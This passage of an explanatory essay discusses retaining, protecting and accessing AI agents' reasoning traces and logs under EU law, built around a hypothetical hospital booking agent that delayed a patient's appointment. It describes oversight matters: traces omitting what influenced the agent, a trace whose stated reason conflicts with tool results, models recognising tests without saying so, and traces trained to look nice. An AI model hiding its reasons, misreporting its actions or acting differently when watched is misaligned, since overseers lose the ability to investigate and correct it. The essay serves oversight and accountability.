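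These duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

It is debatable whether a trace is an "event" that the log must include. A trace can help someone identify a risk, which is one of the log's three purposes. But the only detailed list in Article 12 concerns systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. It requires records of times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result, but nothing like the system's reasoning. A hospital could plausibly argue that complete records of inputs, tool calls and bookings are enough.

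The GDPR is a reason to store less. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose and requires organisations to delete or anonymise it when they no longer need it. Article 9 gives health data extra protection. A trace that mentions a patient's psychiatrist clearly contains health data, and the model's guesses about the patient's health probably count too. Data minimisation allows the hospital to keep the trace, but only for a stated purpose. Investigating harmful bookings could justify storing the agent's reason for choosing a date, but not every diagnosis it copied.

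Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them. On a natural reading, this includes any personal data about the patient in a stored trace, although the hospital might have to remove details about other people. If the hospital has only an encrypted trace, it would need the model company's help to answer her request.

The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months unless data protection law provides otherwise, so it doesn't settle the conflict between keeping logs and protecting personal data. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but those changes were still under negotiation in July 2026.

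### Where the law names traces

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions reasoning traces, but it is voluntary and applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to hospitals. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement powers, including requests for access to models, start on 2 August 2026.

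The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), deals with traces in several places.

- Before release, teams that evaluate a model should have access to its traces "as appropriate".
- After release, an adequate number of independent evaluators should have free access to the most capable version on the market and to its traces, "if available". They should also have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and its traces. There is an exception for models no riskier than one that has already passed the process.
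- Developers should tell the EU's AI Office about changes that affect their safeguards, and the examples include traces that people find harder to read.
- Monitoring hidden traces and logging in ways that preserve privacy are both on a list of example methods for watching a model after release. Developers have to take the list into account, but they don't have to use every method.

The access provisions give evaluators the traces that a model writes during their own tests, but not the hospital's log. An outside expert can therefore test whether a model's traces tend to omit the reasons for its answers without reading any patient data, which removes one of the main privacy objections to giving experts access.

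After a serious incident, the code also requires developers to analyse the root cause, describe the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, and keep the documentation for at least five years. It doesn't specify whether "outputs" includes a hidden trace. The trace would normally strengthen an analysis of why an agent acted as it did, but keeping documentation about one incident for five years is very different from keeping everyone's traces for that long.

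### How long to keep the raw trace

The strongest reason to keep raw traces is that people often learn about harm long after it happens. Suppose the heart patient goes into hospital with heart failure before her new appointment, and her family asks two months later why the agent delayed her check-up. If the supplier deletes all traces after 30 days, investigators won't have the agent's stated reason.

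Stored traces are also useful for audits and for detecting misuse. An auditor can read the traces from a random sample of bookings, including ones that caused no complaint. When a monitoring team learns of a new kind of misuse, it can search old traces for earlier cases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) argues more broadly that logs and traces make an AI system's work easier to audit than the same work done by people, and that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for human workers. This argument applies less to the hospital, which can't monitor the agent continuously without also collecting information about patients.

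In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), the full study behind its findings on the decline of oversight. The study recommends that developers keep logs sufficient to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. It also recommends that they use several kinds of monitoring, track whether the methods they rely on are weakening, and keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. In a more personal introduction to the study, Taylor lists logging and incident response among the neglected areas of oversight.

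"Sufficient to reproduce" is a demanding standard because it requires the exact input, the tool results, the model version and the settings as well as the trace. It doesn't require a company to keep all of this forever for every routine request. How long to keep it depends partly on how quickly problems are discovered.

Suppose a company deletes most traces after a fixed period but keeps those that its monitor flags. The share of incidents for which a trace survives is:

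f + (1 − f) × d

Here f is the share of incidents that the monitor flags, and d is the share of unflagged incidents that people discover before the deletion date. If the monitor flags 40% of incidents and people discover half of the rest within 30 days, a trace survives for 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of incidents. If keeping traces for 180 days raises d to 90%, a trace survives for 94%.

The longer period also gives a thief who breaks into the log six times as many traces. A hospital network with 10,000 requests a day would store about 1.8 million traces instead of 300,000. Published agent logs have already exposed passwords and keys, and a stolen hospital log would expose medical histories.

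Lawsuits are another reason to store less. A stored trace may become evidence in *discovery*, the stage of a case when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A court can also stop a company from deleting its records. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September.

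A trace can also make a company look guiltier than it is. If the agent had written "this patient is unreliable", the family's lawyer could present that as the hospital's reason for the delay, even if the sentence had no effect on the date. But the same log might show that the agent did nothing wrong, and avoiding embarrassment is a poor reason to delete records that could help the hospital learn about its own mistakes. Deleting them may also be illegal once the hospital expects a lawsuit.

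The hospital also shouldn't assume its supplier will keep the log. Article 12 covers a system's lifetime, and the software company Flux Point Studios points out that this is often longer than the contract with the supplier.

### Who should see it

Companies can combine several policies on access and retention, because a patient, an outside evaluator and a support engineer need different things.

| Policy | Main argument for it | Main weakness | Who uses or supports it |
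|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure to users | Users can notice hidden instructions and mistakes | It can expose other people's data and help competitors | DeepSeek makes it possible by releasing its models' weights |
| Summaries only | Users get an explanation without the harmful or secret parts | A summary can misrepresent the trace | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
| Raw access for vetted evaluators | Outsiders can check a developer's safety claims | The public has to trust the evaluators | The EU code of practice |
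| Short retention, with flagged cases kept | It limits what a breach can expose | The company loses evidence of harm that nobody notices in time | Anthropic's 2025 terms were similar |

Full disclosure is most attractive when a trace contains only the user's own information. It is much riskier in the hospital, where the agent may have compared several patients before choosing a slot. Full disclosure could also affect future models, because a company whose customers read every trace has a commercial reason to train traces to "look nice". The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to avoid such training if they can.

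A summary of the reasoning trace works for a patient who wants to know why her appointment moved, as long as someone can check it against the full trace. The hospital could give her a better explanation by basing it on the booking rules and calendar results, which are easier to verify than the model's stated reasoning.

Vetted access is the best answer to companies judging their own traces, but evaluators need privacy too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have reason to protect their unpublished test questions. A developer that stored traces from their tests could learn the questions and train on them. The EU code therefore asks developers not to store or analyse evaluators' pre-release test runs without permission, and not to train on their post-release runs.

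Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators should have access to a model's internals as well as its traces, because a model may recognise that it is being tested without writing this in its trace. Evaluators could look for signs of this in the internals, but giving them access also increases the risk that someone steals the model.

The supplier's support engineer needs much less. She could find most faults from timestamps, error messages and tool calls with the patient's name replaced. If she needs the raw trace, she could request it for a stated reason, and the software could record that she opened it. A smaller group could have full access to investigate serious incidents. This slows some repairs, but it does less harm than letting every engineer see every patient's appointments.

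### What a log can prove after an incident

When the hospital investigates the delayed check-up, it should look at the log of tool calls first. The log shows that the calendar offered the Tuesday and that the agent booked a date more than two weeks later. This is strong evidence as long as the log was written by the software that carried out the calls. An account written by the model could contain mistakes or inventions.

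The trace shows what the model wrote before it made the booking. It explains why the agent avoided Thursday, but the model's claim that the Friday was the first suitable date conflicts with the calendar results. Investigators could notice this only because they had both records. With the trace alone, they might have concluded that the clinic was full.

Neither record shows why the agent skipped Tuesday. The receptionist's note about missed visits might have influenced it. The trace doesn't mention the note, but this is weak evidence against its influence because models often leave out what influenced them. A mention would have been a good lead, though the agent could still have skipped Tuesday for another reason.

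Investigators can test the suspicion as in a hint test, by running the agent 100 times with the note and 100 times without it. Suppose the agent chooses the Friday 62 times with the note and 9 times without. The note then accounts for at least (62 − 9) / 62, or about 85%, of the Friday bookings made with it. Investigators can't be certain that the note caused this particular booking, but this is much better evidence than the trace. They can also look for other patients with similar notes.

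Investigators can run this test only if the log contains the full input and they still have access to the same version of the model. With a closed model, the hospital would need the company to keep that version available. The test would also require the patient's health data, which is a reason to limit who can run it.

The actions alone would have been a weaker starting point. Taylor and colleagues call monitoring only actions a floor for oversight, useful mainly when a harmful action is obviously incriminating. Booking a Friday appointment does not look incriminating. UK AISI found that experts disagree about whether monitoring actions, together with safeguards such as blocking or reversing them, will be enough to prevent harm. Even if it is, the trace still helps an investigator who wants to know why an agent acted.

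The log also has to include what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak supervision. If a receptionist approved the Friday appointment, investigators need to know what she saw and whether she had the authority to change it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, warns that organisations often have only an organisation chart as evidence of this. It recommends recording the named reviewer, what that person can decide, when they should step in and whom they should alert.

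Investigators with access to the weights can also examine the network's internal activity. Storing that activity would take an enormous amount of space, but they can recreate it, apart from small rounding differences, by running the logged prompt and trace through the same model. They can then check, for instance, whether the receptionist's note was active in the network when the model chose the date. They need the original text for this, because if the only surviving copy has "[CLINIC]" where the model wrote "psychiatrist", the network will process different words from the ones it processed the first time.
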